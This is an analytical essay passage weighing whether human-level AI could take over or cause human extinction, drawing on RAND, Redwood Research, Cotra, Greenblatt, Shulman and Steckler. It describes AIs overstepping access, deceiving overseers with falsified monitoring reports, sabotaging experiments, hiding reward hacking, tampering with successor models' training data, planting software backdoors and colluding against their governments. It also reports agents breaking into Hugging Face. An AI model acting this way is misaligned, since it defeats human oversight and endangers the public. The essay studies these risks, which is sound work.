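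Surviving is much easier than taking over, though. Rogue AIs would have to steal or pay for computing power that companies also want. If they obtained 1% of the chips made through 2027, they could run about 330,000 to 1.7 million agents on the strongest models, but everyone else's agents would outnumber them by about a hundred to one. Rogue populations are about this size in a scenario on the AI Alignment Forum adapted from *AI 2027*, with 100,000 copies in November 2026 and about a million in early 2027. A million hostile agents could do a lot of damage, but a very large company has as many employees. Karnofsky's argument therefore requires many of the AIs that people use to take the rogue AIs' side.

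### Would so many workers be useful?

If a manager got a million new employees on the same day, somebody would have to decide what each of them does, who reports to whom, and which tasks must wait for others. Guarding a million buildings might be manageable because each guard can work alone, but designing a new weapon is much harder to divide among many workers.

Research has limits that no number of workers can remove. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, uses the example of a robot factory trying to double its productivity. However many engineers join the project, they won't finish in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows how severe this limit can be. If a fraction s of a project has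 to happen in sequence and N workers share the rest, then compared with one worker the project goes faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

If 5% of the work must be done in sequence, a thousand copies finish 19.6 times as fast as one copy, and 300 million copies finish 20 times as fast. Amodei's smaller but faster population would do better, since quick thinking shortens the sequential part too. But it wouldn't speed up growing cells or building a factory, and Amodei agrees that the response time of the physical world may limit his AIs.

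Trammell also gives reasons to think copies would be easier to organise than people. They can all start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training, and they presumably won't leave to start rival companies. He expects a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work at once, but he expects limits to remain.

A takeover would also involve plenty of work that is easy to divide. A million copies could each search a different computer for security holes or write to a different potential recruit. So large numbers would probably help AIs a great deal with hacking, fraud and persuasion, and much less with inventing weapons or planning a campaign.

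Their lack of bodies is harder to get around. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), the physical side of scientific research will probably have advanced proportionally less than the digital side by 2030. Denain and Rivière point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) that robots are physical objects, which companies can't copy the way they copy software. But Karnofsky argues that AIs could pay or persuade people to act for them and could operate robots and weapons remotely. Amodei adds that people already do a great deal for others they have never met.

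These replies are good evidence that AIs could get things done in the world, but weaker evidence that they could build an army in secret, because suppliers, builders and recruits might notice. The AIs would also rely on human industry for their electricity and chips.

### States, data centres and off switches

Governments probably wouldn't leave one company alone with 300 million AIs for a year. The first country with human-level AI would frighten its rivals, who might steal the model, sabotage its data centres or race to build their own. The owners would also have urgent uses for their computers, including military ones, so the AIs might never get a quiet period to prepare.

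But international rivalry could help AIs too. A government that feared an attack might build data centres underground, with their own power supplies and strong protection against missiles. These would be much like the headquarters that Karnofsky's AIs need, and humans would have paid to build them.

Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power between companies or countries would protect humanity, because the outcome in his scenario depends on the number and resources of AIs compared with people. This follows if AIs everywhere side with each other, but those who argue from rivalry reject that assumption. If each country's AIs remain loyal to it, the hundreds of millions of AIs controlled by others are a strong defence against any group that rebels.

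Data centres are also vulnerable. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips in January 2026. They needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice New York City's consumption. The largest known data centre has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, so about twenty sites that size could have held all the world's AI chips. Governments could easily find such sites and cut off their power or bomb them. Karnofsky accepts this, which is why the AIs in his argument need a headquarters before their hostility becomes obvious.

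This defence weakens as chips improve, because the same number of agents can run at a smaller site. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a benchmark in which Nvidia's newer chips ran about 61,400 agents per megawatt of power and its older ones about 2,600. At these rates, a million agents would need about 385 megawatts with the older chips but only 16 with the newer ones. A 16-megawatt site wouldn't stand out among ordinary data centres. Even a government that knew it had a problem might struggle to tell which sites to attack, and it would hesitate to shut them all down if its hospitals and banks depended on them.

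### Would the copies cooperate?

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs cooperate and describes what would happen if they did. Anyone who uses his essay to estimate direct risk therefore has to multiply by the probability that they would cooperate.

Copies of an AI could cooperate easily if they were exactly alike, but even small differences would make cooperation difficult. Suppose a plot needs 10,000 copies, and each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it to people. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. If they are so similar that they all decide the same way, the chance is 99.9%.

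Similarity between copies also has drawbacks. Trammell notes that copies of today's AIs have highly correlated biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Copies planning a takeover would tend to overlook the same flaws in their plan. If developers found a question that made one copy reveal its intentions, they could put it to all the others too.

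Copies of one model might still pursue different aims. Amodei points out that models show different personalities in different circumstances, and copies working for different people would receive different instructions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares acknowledge on their book's website that today's AI fleets don't all work in harmony, though OpenAI's agents did coordinate without permission during a security test in July 2026.

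The obstacles to cooperation seem to be the most serious weakness in Karnofsky's argument, at least for current systems. They may become less serious if companies train copies to work together in large teams, which companies have obvious commercial reasons to do.

### Is it still human-level?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think AI needs large numbers of copies to take over the world. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, they argue that people need a civilisation to do so because individual people are limited in ways that AIs may not be. Even if AIs did need a million copies, there would be little delay between their becoming smart enough to take over with that many and that many running. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were already running at any given time in August 2025. AIs could also use humanity's industry until they had built something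 better.

Their point about copying supports Karnofsky. The rest mostly doesn't, because they are describing AI far more capable than any person, and they say they put little weight on comparing AI copies with individual people. If they are right, what matters is how smart the AI is, and large numbers are neither necessary nor especially interesting. That is compatible with the claim that human-level AI is dangerous mainly as a step towards something smarter.

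A large enough population might count as superintelligent even if none of its members did. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields.

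The last of these sounds like Karnofsky's population, but Bostrom sets a high bar. His example is an imaginary planet with a million times as many people as the Earth and the same means of communication. Three hundred million human-level AIs that cooperated only as well as people do would be more like another United States, which is very powerful but hasn't taken over the world. To count as a collective superintelligence, they would need to be far better organised than any human society. Amodei's AIs come closer to superintelligence, since a population running at 100 times human speed is arguably a speed superintelligence whatever its size.

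Whether many copies of a human-level AI could pass Genewein and colleagues' test for superintelligence depends on the task. The test compares a system with tens of thousands of experts. If there were 30,000 experts, they would do 300,000 years of work in ten years, and 300 million copies would do as much in about nine hours. The copies would pass easily on a problem that divides into separate parts. They might fail on one where each idea depends on the last, because most of them would have nothing to do.

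Calling the whole population of copies a superintelligence would preserve the premise that human-level AI can't take over, but it would undermine the conclusion that the danger lies in AI development. Companies could create this sort of superintelligence by buying more chips, without making any copy smarter. If hundreds of millions of cooperating copies could overpower humanity, an agreement to stop training more capable models would not remove that danger. Governments would also have to limit how many copies ran or how freely they could work together.

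## Could human-level AI kill everyone and keep itself running?

Even hundreds of millions of copies of a human-level AI would depend on people to generate their electricity and make their chips. To kill everyone, the copies would have to reach people in the remotest parts of the planet. To keep running afterward, they would also have to do all the work that people had done to keep them running.

### The RAND study

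In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could kill everyone. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong. They did not consider whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and they counted only the death of every human as extinction.

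Vermeer's own account of the study, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American, covers three cases, starting with nuclear war. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, and even if an AI launched them all, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. There aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

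Disease is harder to dismiss. An illness that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they reached. The AI's main obstacle would be reaching communities that had cut themselves off. The team couldn't say whether extinction by this route was likely, but couldn't rule it out.

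The last case involves gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make every year, could make the whole Earth too hot to live on. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the report calls this a true extinction threat that could falsify its hypothesis, but finds it unclear how AI would help bring it about.

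One of the three cases could cause extinction, one might, and one probably couldn't. Vermeer and his colleagues add that none of them would plausibly end in extinction unless someone intended it, and even then the obstacles would be enormous. They also note that an attacker might combine several methods, so no single one would have to kill everyone. That weakens the reassuring result about nuclear war, which assumes that nothing else is going wrong.

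### Which of the four abilities could a human-level AI have?

The study concludes that an AI would fail to exterminate humanity unless it had four things:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
4. the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers

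A human-level AI could have the goal of killing everyone. Wanting something terrible takes no special intelligence, and a person could deliberately give an AI that goal. But very few goals require everyone to be dead.

Control over physical systems depends mostly on what people connect the AI to. Armed forces have strong reasons to keep software away from nuclear launch decisions, but factory owners have strong reasons to let AI run their plants. Samsung plans to fully or almost fully automate its factories by 2030, with AI agents supervising the machines, according to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026). An AI wouldn't need to be unusually clever to misuse a factory it had been asked to run.

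People of ordinary ability deceive each other all the time, so a human-level AI could presumably do so too. But fooling one factory manager is much easier than fooling every inspector, supplier and intelligence agency for years. In the gas case, an AI would have to hide production on something like the scale of the plastics industry, and then hide the warming. An AI with only human powers of deception seems very unlikely to manage this.

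No AI today could survive without human maintainers. Unlike an AI's objective or its skill at deception, its ability to survive without people depends as much on the world as on the AI, and even a brilliant AI would fail if nobody had built any robots. If robots already ran the mines and power stations, a mediocre AI might manage.

According to the study, the AI needs the fourth ability because some people would survive both the initial disaster and the collapse of society, and the AI would have to go on killing them. This reasoning fits the disease case well but the gas case less well, because the gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years and would keep heating the planet even if the AI stopped running.

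### Does the killing have to be sudden?

Critics of the study say it uses the wrong test, because conquerors seldom kill all the people they want to rule. In May 1940, German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of about nine million, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control of the world in a similar way could kill everyone later, by any method and over any length of time, or let them die out.

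This seems right, so the difficulty of killing eight billion people who are fighting back doesn't cap the risk of extinction from AI. But the slow route requires human-level AI to take control first, so it can't be more likely than that takeover.

It is also unclear how often a takeover would end in extinction. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a set of rough estimates from a nonprofit that works on AI safety, supposes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power. It then puts the chance that every human is dead within 300 years, as a result, at about 25%. If extinction doesn't happen, it expects about 35% of people to die anyway, so the expected share of people killed is:

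0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

Most of the extinction risk in these estimates, about 15 percentage points of the 25, comes from the possibility that AIs would build so many factories and power plants that the Earth became uninhabitable, even without any hostility toward people. About 4 more points come from AIs that want people dead, and about 5 from the violence of the takeover itself. An AI that cared about people even slightly could easily spare them, because keeping them alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month. Redwood Research thinks it 85% likely that AIs would have at least this small a motive. One commenter puts the chance at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction far more likely.

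These figures don't apply directly to AI that stays at human level. Boiling the oceans with waste heat would take an industry vastly larger than today's, and human-level AIs would build it more slowly than superintelligent ones, if they could build it at all. But Redwood Research expects weaker AIs to kill more people during a takeover, because they would have more trouble securing their position otherwise. If human-level AIs had a 4% chance of taking over, and a takeover had a 25% chance of leading to extinction, the overall risk would be 1%. The risk would be lower if the difficulty of building that industry mattered more than the extra killing, and higher if it mattered less.

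### An AI that killed everyone might doom itself

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of AI, replies that if this happened in a world like ours, the AI would probably die as well. People run the power plants and make replacements for the many parts that break. The specialised chips that run AI last about five to seven years, and making new ones involves one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. A few companies in different countries do the crucial steps, and much of their knowledge exists only in their engineers' heads.

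A clever AI might work out how to do all of this itself, but unless it had practised, its survival would depend on skills it had never tried. AI Impacts argues that practising would give people a warning, since it's much easier to notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own electricity grid than to notice it lying about its aims.

In January 2026, Cotra defined a milestone for this problem. She calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings, and eventually mine quartz, turn it into silicon and make new chips. Cotra argues that AIs would need to be self-sufficient before killing the last person.

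AIs are a long way from keeping themselves running. In a 2026 debate with Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the current AI population. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* discusses why the number is so large. If a machine at a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, somebody has to be at that mine. The same goes for crawl spaces, telephone poles and logging sites all over the world.

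Lee also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge concerns the quirks of particular machines. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly and improving. Learning this way would require a lot of working machinery to practise on, and time in which nothing essential breaks.

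The LessWrong post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI without robots could either kill everyone along with itself or rule over living people. To rule a world without people, it would need an industry that runs without them. According to the post, this industry would grow to about the size of the world economy, and chip factories would be the main difficulty. Other countries would probably see it being built and could attack it before it was finished.

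AI might not need robots if it could invent microscopic machines that reproduce themselves. Cotra takes this possibility seriously, but she imagines superintelligent systems inventing them. That risk would come from building more advanced AI, so it gives no reason to think that human-level AI could keep itself running without humans.

### Could a few machines be enough?

Some people think the AI wouldn't need a working chip industry when people died, only a good chance of building one later. Suppose an AI as smart as John von Neumann ran on a chip connected to a solar panel and controlled two robots. The robots could scavenge chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and each set would run another copy of the AI. Solar panels last about thirty years, and the chips might last longer than AI Impacts assumes if the AI kept them clean and cool. With no competitors, it could also make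 new chips by simple, slow methods that no company today would find worthwhile.

The usual objection is that the electricity grid would collapse within days or weeks. That would shut down most data centres, but it wouldn't affect an AI with its own solar panels.

Two robots probably wouldn't be enough, though. If each is broken on 10% of days, independently of the other, then both are broken on the same day 1% of the time. On that day there is nothing left to carry out repairs. The chance of getting through a year without such a day is:

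0.99^365 ≈ 0.026, or about 2.6%

With ten robots, the chance that all of them are broken on a given day falls to one in ten billion. Real breakdowns wouldn't be independent, since robots of the same design wear out in the same places and might need the same missing part. Still, the calculation suggests that an AI could get started with dozens or hundreds of robots and a stock of spares, without a copy of the world economy. The robots would have to be able to repair each other and do unfamiliar jobs outdoors.

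An AI might also not care about surviving. AI Impacts argues that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power, but acknowledges that some people commit murder-suicide. An AI could do something similar, misjudge its chances of surviving, or carry out the wishes of a person who wanted everyone dead.

This reply works against the AI Impacts argument, which is about motives, but not against the RAND study. An AI willing to die would still have to finish killing everyone before it stopped running. If the data centres shut down a few weeks after the workers died, survivors on islands and in the far north would outlast the AI.

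### How far have robots come?

The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, including more than 600,000 that factories installed that year. Most do a fixed job and rely on people to bring them parts and repair them. The best evidence about whether AI could do without people comes from general-purpose robots, especially humanoids, which can use tools and buildings designed for human bodies.

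Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports that manufacturers shipped almost 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. But only about 30% went into real work. The rest went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data. The research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to be using humanoids in production in manufacturing or supply chains by 2028. Elon Musk said in October that Tesla would need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year.

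The robots now in use mostly move things. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that, a year into a trial at a Chinese car-parts factory, about a dozen humanoids were loading parts with a success rate above 98%. They took 35 to 40 seconds for each part, while a skilled worker takes about 15, and they had needed some 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. City News Service estimates that robots are at least eight years away from skilled jobs such as welding and wiring.

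The robots' slowness isn't a serious obstacle to self-sufficiency, since a robot that worked 168 hours a week at 40% of human speed would get more done than a person working 40. Their errors are a bigger problem. A robot that succeeds 98% of the time at each step would complete a fifty-step repair only 36% of the time if it couldn't correct its mistakes. In a factory, a person deals with these failures, but after human extinction another robot would have to.

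Robots do even worse in places they don't know. Figure, a Californian company, tested its humanoids on chores such as folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that they completed 56% of the trials. A version trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed only 9%, so the technology is improving quickly, but a derelict power station is a much harder place to work than a home.

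Cotra and Lee disagree about what limits the robots. Cotra suspects their brains are the bigger problem, and recent evidence partly supports her. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the best robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity, and that Astra, which OpenAI didn't design to control machines, taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. A humanoid that would have cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s now costs about $50,000.

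Lee thinks robot bodies are inadequate too. Robot hands still can't match the sensitivity of human hands, which can find a single grain of sand by touch. Robots also wear out, while a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. He expects companies to keep buying specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job and to hire people for the rest. That would work well economically, but it would leave AI dependent on people.

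If robots do become good enough, there could be enough of them soon. The market research firm IDC expects more than 750,000 humanoids a year by 2030. If production then doubled every year, about 47 million would be built from 2030 to 2035. That is similar in size to the workforce that Cotra thinks AI needs now, although a robot might replace more or less than one person.

A hostile AI wouldn't have to build these robots itself. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that an attacker might be "one software update or hack away" from controlling large numbers of them. This adds to Vermeer's earlier study by suggesting that ordinary commerce might supply a missing ability. To reduce the danger, they suggest keeping robots specialised and letting them receive new software only through a cable at an authorised charging station. Both measures would make it harder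 for an AI to replace people, even if it had human-level abilities and many copies of itself.

### What forecasters expect

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked forecasters and specialists to estimate and debate the risks of catastrophe. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant who thought the most common argument against extinction by AI was that killing nearly everyone would be incredibly difficult. Forecasters pointed to the large populations in remote and harsh places, which might survive a nuclear or biological attack. An AI might not bother to hunt down people who posed no threat to it.

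The reply is that those people would still have to live with the side effects of whatever the AI did next, such as an enormous expansion of industry. This route also dominates Redwood Research's estimates, and it depends on what happens long after the initial attack. The article is about a misaligned superintelligence, so the tournament's argument that killing everyone is difficult holds up better for AI that stays at human level.

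Numerical forecasts of extinction don't settle much. Vermeer says that forecasters often give AI a 0% to 10% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and his team doubted that such figures were useful for policy. Newer estimates from industry insiders also don't all refer to the same event. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some insiders use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include outcomes that people would survive. There is no scientific way to calculate the odds of either.

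Forecasts of self-sufficient AI are more informative about the survival problem. Cotra thinks such AI might arrive within five years and is more likely than not to arrive within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never arrives. He bases this on delivery robots and self-driving cars, which worked well years before they were common. Both say they would change their minds if robots improved much faster or more slowly than they expect.

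Cotra's forecast assumes large increases in AI's general intelligence as well as better robots, so self-sufficiency would take longer if AI progress stopped at human level. But companies could keep improving batteries, motors and robot hands, and training AI on one physical job after another, as long as it was profitable. They could do a great deal of this in Lee's fifty years, and AI would need fewer and fewer people.

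## Could it seize power while humans are still needed?

An AI that depended on people to run its power stations would have to keep some of them alive, but it could still rule them. Human rulers also depend on the people they rule. A ruler needs enough armed people, or armed machines, that obey.

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) describes three broad ways an AI might get this obedience. It could take control of weapons that armies already have, make its own, or persuade or threaten leaders into ordering their armies not to fight. Steckler thinks all three are much harder than AI safety researchers suppose.

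Some of those researchers have in mind AI that is already well past human level, so their scenarios are examples of the danger the claim describes, not evidence against it. Karnofsky's argument on Cold Takes doesn't depend on further AI progress. The other arguments count against the claim only if they don't depend on it either.

### Winning over leaders

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman describes this route in detail. He starts with hacking. AIs that controlled the computers used to train and monitor them could send their developers reassuring reports. They could then steal money and hire people, including criminals, under false pretences.

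After that, they could put pressure on governments. An AI that had hacked enough devices might know where a president was and threaten to have him killed. It could threaten a whole country with a biological weapon. It could also offer technology to a country that was behind in AI, such as North Korea, in return for workers and factories.

Patel hoped that no government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman replied that a government might fear that a rival would help the AI if it refused. A government threatened with a biological attack would also be choosing between certain death now and a promise of good treatment that might be kept.

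People have also used deception to gain power. Patel gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who spent decades convincing racist politicians that he was their ally, then did the opposite of what they expected once he was president. If Johnson could do this, an AI wouldn't need superhuman deception to gain power the same way.

But Shulman's AIs have abilities beyond Johnson's. He calls the skill of effective human politicians a lower bound, and imagines AIs that negotiate far better than anyone alive. They also design biological weapons after their scientific ability has increased enormously. The Soviet Union had about 50,000 people working on such weapons and, according to Shulman, didn't develop much with the technology of the day. Modern biotechnology is more powerful, so human-level AIs might do better, but a government would have less reason to surrender to a threat that might not work.

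The offer of technology would also be less attractive. A human-level AI could offer a less advanced country copies of itself, which would be extremely valuable if the country had nothing as good. But if AI progress had stopped, other countries would eventually catch up and the offer would lose its value, so the AI would have to make it early.

Even a successful deal might win the AI only one country. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* discusses AIs that rule through human puppets. An AI might become the secret adviser of North Korea's dictator, but in the United States it would need a puppet who could win elections. The post argues that ruling several countries this way at once would be difficult, and that other AIs could take over other countries in the meantime.

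Human-level AI might come to control a small dictatorship this way. That would be terrible for the people who lived there, but it would be far from controlling the world. The route to world power that Shulman describes depends on more advanced AI.

### Becoming indispensable

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, described another route in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He calls it "humans give the AIs everything they need" and thinks it may be the most plausible. In this scenario, misaligned AIs behave well, help cure diseases and build up industry, while sabotaging the experiments that would reveal their aims. People conclude that AI has turned out fine. The AIs take power openly only when they run the factories and armies and people are starting to get in their way. They might never need to if people go on believing that humans are in charge.

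Greenblatt mentions this among the routes that might not require very superhuman AI. It mostly requires patience and consistent lying, which human-level AIs could manage if enough of them cooperated. But the cures and vast new industries that persuade people to hand over control probably require more advanced AI. With human-level AI, the process would probably be slower. Companies and governments would give AI more work because it was cheap and reliable, and after a few decades they might have nobody left who could do the work without it.

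The AIs would have to decide how long to wait before trying to seize power. Greenblatt thinks they might act early if they expected companies to replace them with models that had different goals, or if people were getting better at controlling AI. If AI progress stopped, companies would have less reason to replace their models, so the AIs could be more patient, but safety research would continue. AIs that saw their chances shrinking might act too soon and get caught, which is one outcome Greenblatt hopes for.

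Ajeya Cotra explains how this route might begin in her argument about a "rogue swarm". She helped investigate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Steckler quotes her conclusion that agents like these could eventually take over an AI company and seize "hard power", meaning military force.

She described the steps on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Some agents gain enough access to a company's computers to start what she calls a rogue deployment, a group of agents that no person launched or monitors. There might be from a hundred to ten thousand of them, too few for anyone to notice. The company trains a new model every few weeks, and the agents try to recruit each one by sending it instructions or tampering with its training data.

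The agents would also try to mislead the AIs that people use to investigate them. Cotra's team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, and she says the team had no protection against it lying. An investigator might not find a strange mistake suspicious, because AIs make them all the time.

As the company handed over more of its work, the swarm would gain control of the company's operations and the models it built next. By then, governments and armies might depend completely on those models. Cotra thinks agents will quite likely be able to set up a covert and lasting rogue deployment within about six months, unless the companies' security improves dramatically.

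Cotra's argument is a strong reason to worry about human-level AI, but it mostly supports the claim that the risk comes from helping to build more advanced AI. She says the rogue agents would "hitch a ride on the intelligence explosion", so they would take power with the help of much smarter successors. If AI progress stopped, they would only have the help of AIs no smarter than themselves. They could still tamper with the copies that companies and armies were using, and would have longer to do so. Cotra accepts that people would also have more chances to notice, but she doesn't think they necessarily would.

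Her argument about armies relies less on an intelligence explosion. In Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*, she argues that every country's army would eventually need AI to defend against other countries' AI, just as police need cars because criminals have them. If the AIs in the American and Chinese armies were both misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments, even if their goals differed.

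Rival AIs might not keep each other in check, because two human-level AIs could recognise that they would both be better off without their governments. But they would still have to trust each other, and each might do better by telling its own side about the other's offer to collude.

### Turning weapons against their owners

Greenblatt calls his other scenario the "sudden robot coup". The United States and China each build a large army of autonomous robots to compete with the other, and then the robots turn on the people who built them. Steckler cites a LessWrong post, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, as a summary of stories like this. In Shulman's version, a largely automated army disobeys an order, and there may be no battle.

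The builders would presumably install an off switch. Greenblatt points out that this would be awkward to design, because the robots mustn't be able to tamper with the switch or block the signal that triggers it.

The switch would run on software too, and Shulman thinks the AIs that wrote the robots' software could have left weaknesses in it. Patel compares this to a method that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, revealed for giving himself secret access to computers that ran it. Thompson was very clever, but he was human, so human-level AI might be able to do the same.

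The robot coup is the most serious of these scenarios for the claim, because people would give human-level AI the power it lacks. An AI soldier would only have to be loyal to other AIs instead of its commanders, not better than a human soldier. Greenblatt thinks the robots might win even if people believed the robot army was weaker than the human one, because the AIs could launch cyberattacks at the same time.

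However, his more recent version involves more advanced AI. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, he described AIs that learn in training to cheat for high scores, and hide their cheating better as companies punish the cases they catch. Eventually the AIs run most things, including a robot army. One starts a takeover, and the others see a good moment to join. By then they are "very superhuman, or at least quite superhuman". He guessed that the situation would become extremely worrying in about three years.

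In 2025 Greenblatt also said that the chance of an immediate takeover probably wouldn't be very high when AIs first automated a whole AI company. He felt much more optimistic about a world that paused AI progress for a long time around that point. So although he thinks a robot coup could happen near human level, he regards that period as safer than what comes after.

### Would armies hand over control?

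Steckler doubts that armies will automate to the extent these scenarios require. The United States has over two million troops, about 750 foreign bases, thousands of aircraft and tanks, and millions of small arms. People operate this equipment and keep it locked up, and most of it has no connection to the internet. Steckler commanded a company responsible for about $400 million of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

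Today's "AI-enabled" drones still depend heavily on people. Most have human pilots and use narrow AI instead of general-purpose models, and people have to switch them on or load them onto catapults. Armies also replace their equipment slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns had made mounted cavalry obsolete, and the Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

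This is good evidence that AI couldn't take over an army by hacking it in the next few years. It is weaker evidence about a world where AI stays at human level for decades, because militaries do eventually replace old technology, as the cavalry did with its horses and the Pentagon with its floppy disks. Steckler argues that the delay would also make people more aware of the risks of AI, and he may be right. But people might become less careful if armies used AI for thirty years without a disaster.

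An AI wouldn't need to control every tank and rifle to seize power. Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that no single hack or illegal order can cause a catastrophe in today's armies, because soldiers and officers sometimes use their own judgement. If machines replaced enough of them, one hack or one misaligned system might take control of a decisive share of an army's forces.

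Torges suggests borrowing safeguards from the control of nuclear weapons. Armies could use cryptography to check that orders are genuine, and limit how much of the force any one part of the system can reach. They could also require more than one party to approve an attack, or let people or machines lower down refuse illegal orders. He thinks commanders will often resist approval requirements, which restrict what they can do. But they have good reasons to check orders and to limit the damage from one compromised system, since these two safeguards protect their own control. The same two safeguards guard against misaligned AI, which is a reason for optimism about AI takeovers in particular.

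Steckler admits that AI could overcome any one of the obstacles he describes. He thinks takeover is improbable because an AI would have to want to take over, be able to defeat or deter armies, and face careless enough humans, all at once. But these conditions, like the thousand small obstacles, aren't independent, since human carelessness is what would make an AI able to defeat armies.

Much therefore depends on whether people would let AI run most of a major army. Steckler thinks they wouldn't. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, agrees that the physical world is the main obstacle once human-level AI exists in data centres. But he told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that he expects competition between the United States and China to override the usual caution, and a rapid economic transformation to remove the obstacle.

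Steckler also thinks stories about robot coups do harm, because military officials are likely to dismiss them. He would prefer safety advocates to focus on badly controlled AI in today's armies, which he considers a large and immediate threat. Many measures against that threat would also make a takeover less likely.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND has studied how American officials might respond if AI agents started seizing machines. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 participants played the president's most senior national security advisers for two hours. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest.

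The exercise began after a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack by themselves. The agents had spread around the world and were taking control of factories. They didn't communicate, and nobody knew what their goals were.

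The players' biggest difficulty was deciding whom to blame. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched it, they would need China's help to lock down networks quickly. Preparing for war with China while asking for its help would be very hard, so blaming the wrong attacker at the start could ruin the response.

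They also found that the government lacked most of the tools they wanted. It had no good way to shut down particular robots or vehicles without shutting down many others. Nobody had worked out which infrastructure to unplug first. The players wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and secure communications in case the AI had got into the telephone networks. All four groups wanted to attack the rogue AI but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics.

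Participants in two of the runs argued about whether civilians should help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Some feared that civilians would destroy systems the country needed. Many participants thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread this far.

Smith and colleagues' exercises suggest that a government would waste valuable time if AI agents spread this far. They aren't evidence that agents could spread this far, because RAND built that into the scenario. A slow response matters for human-level AI because it would let less capable agents do more damage than they could against a prepared government.

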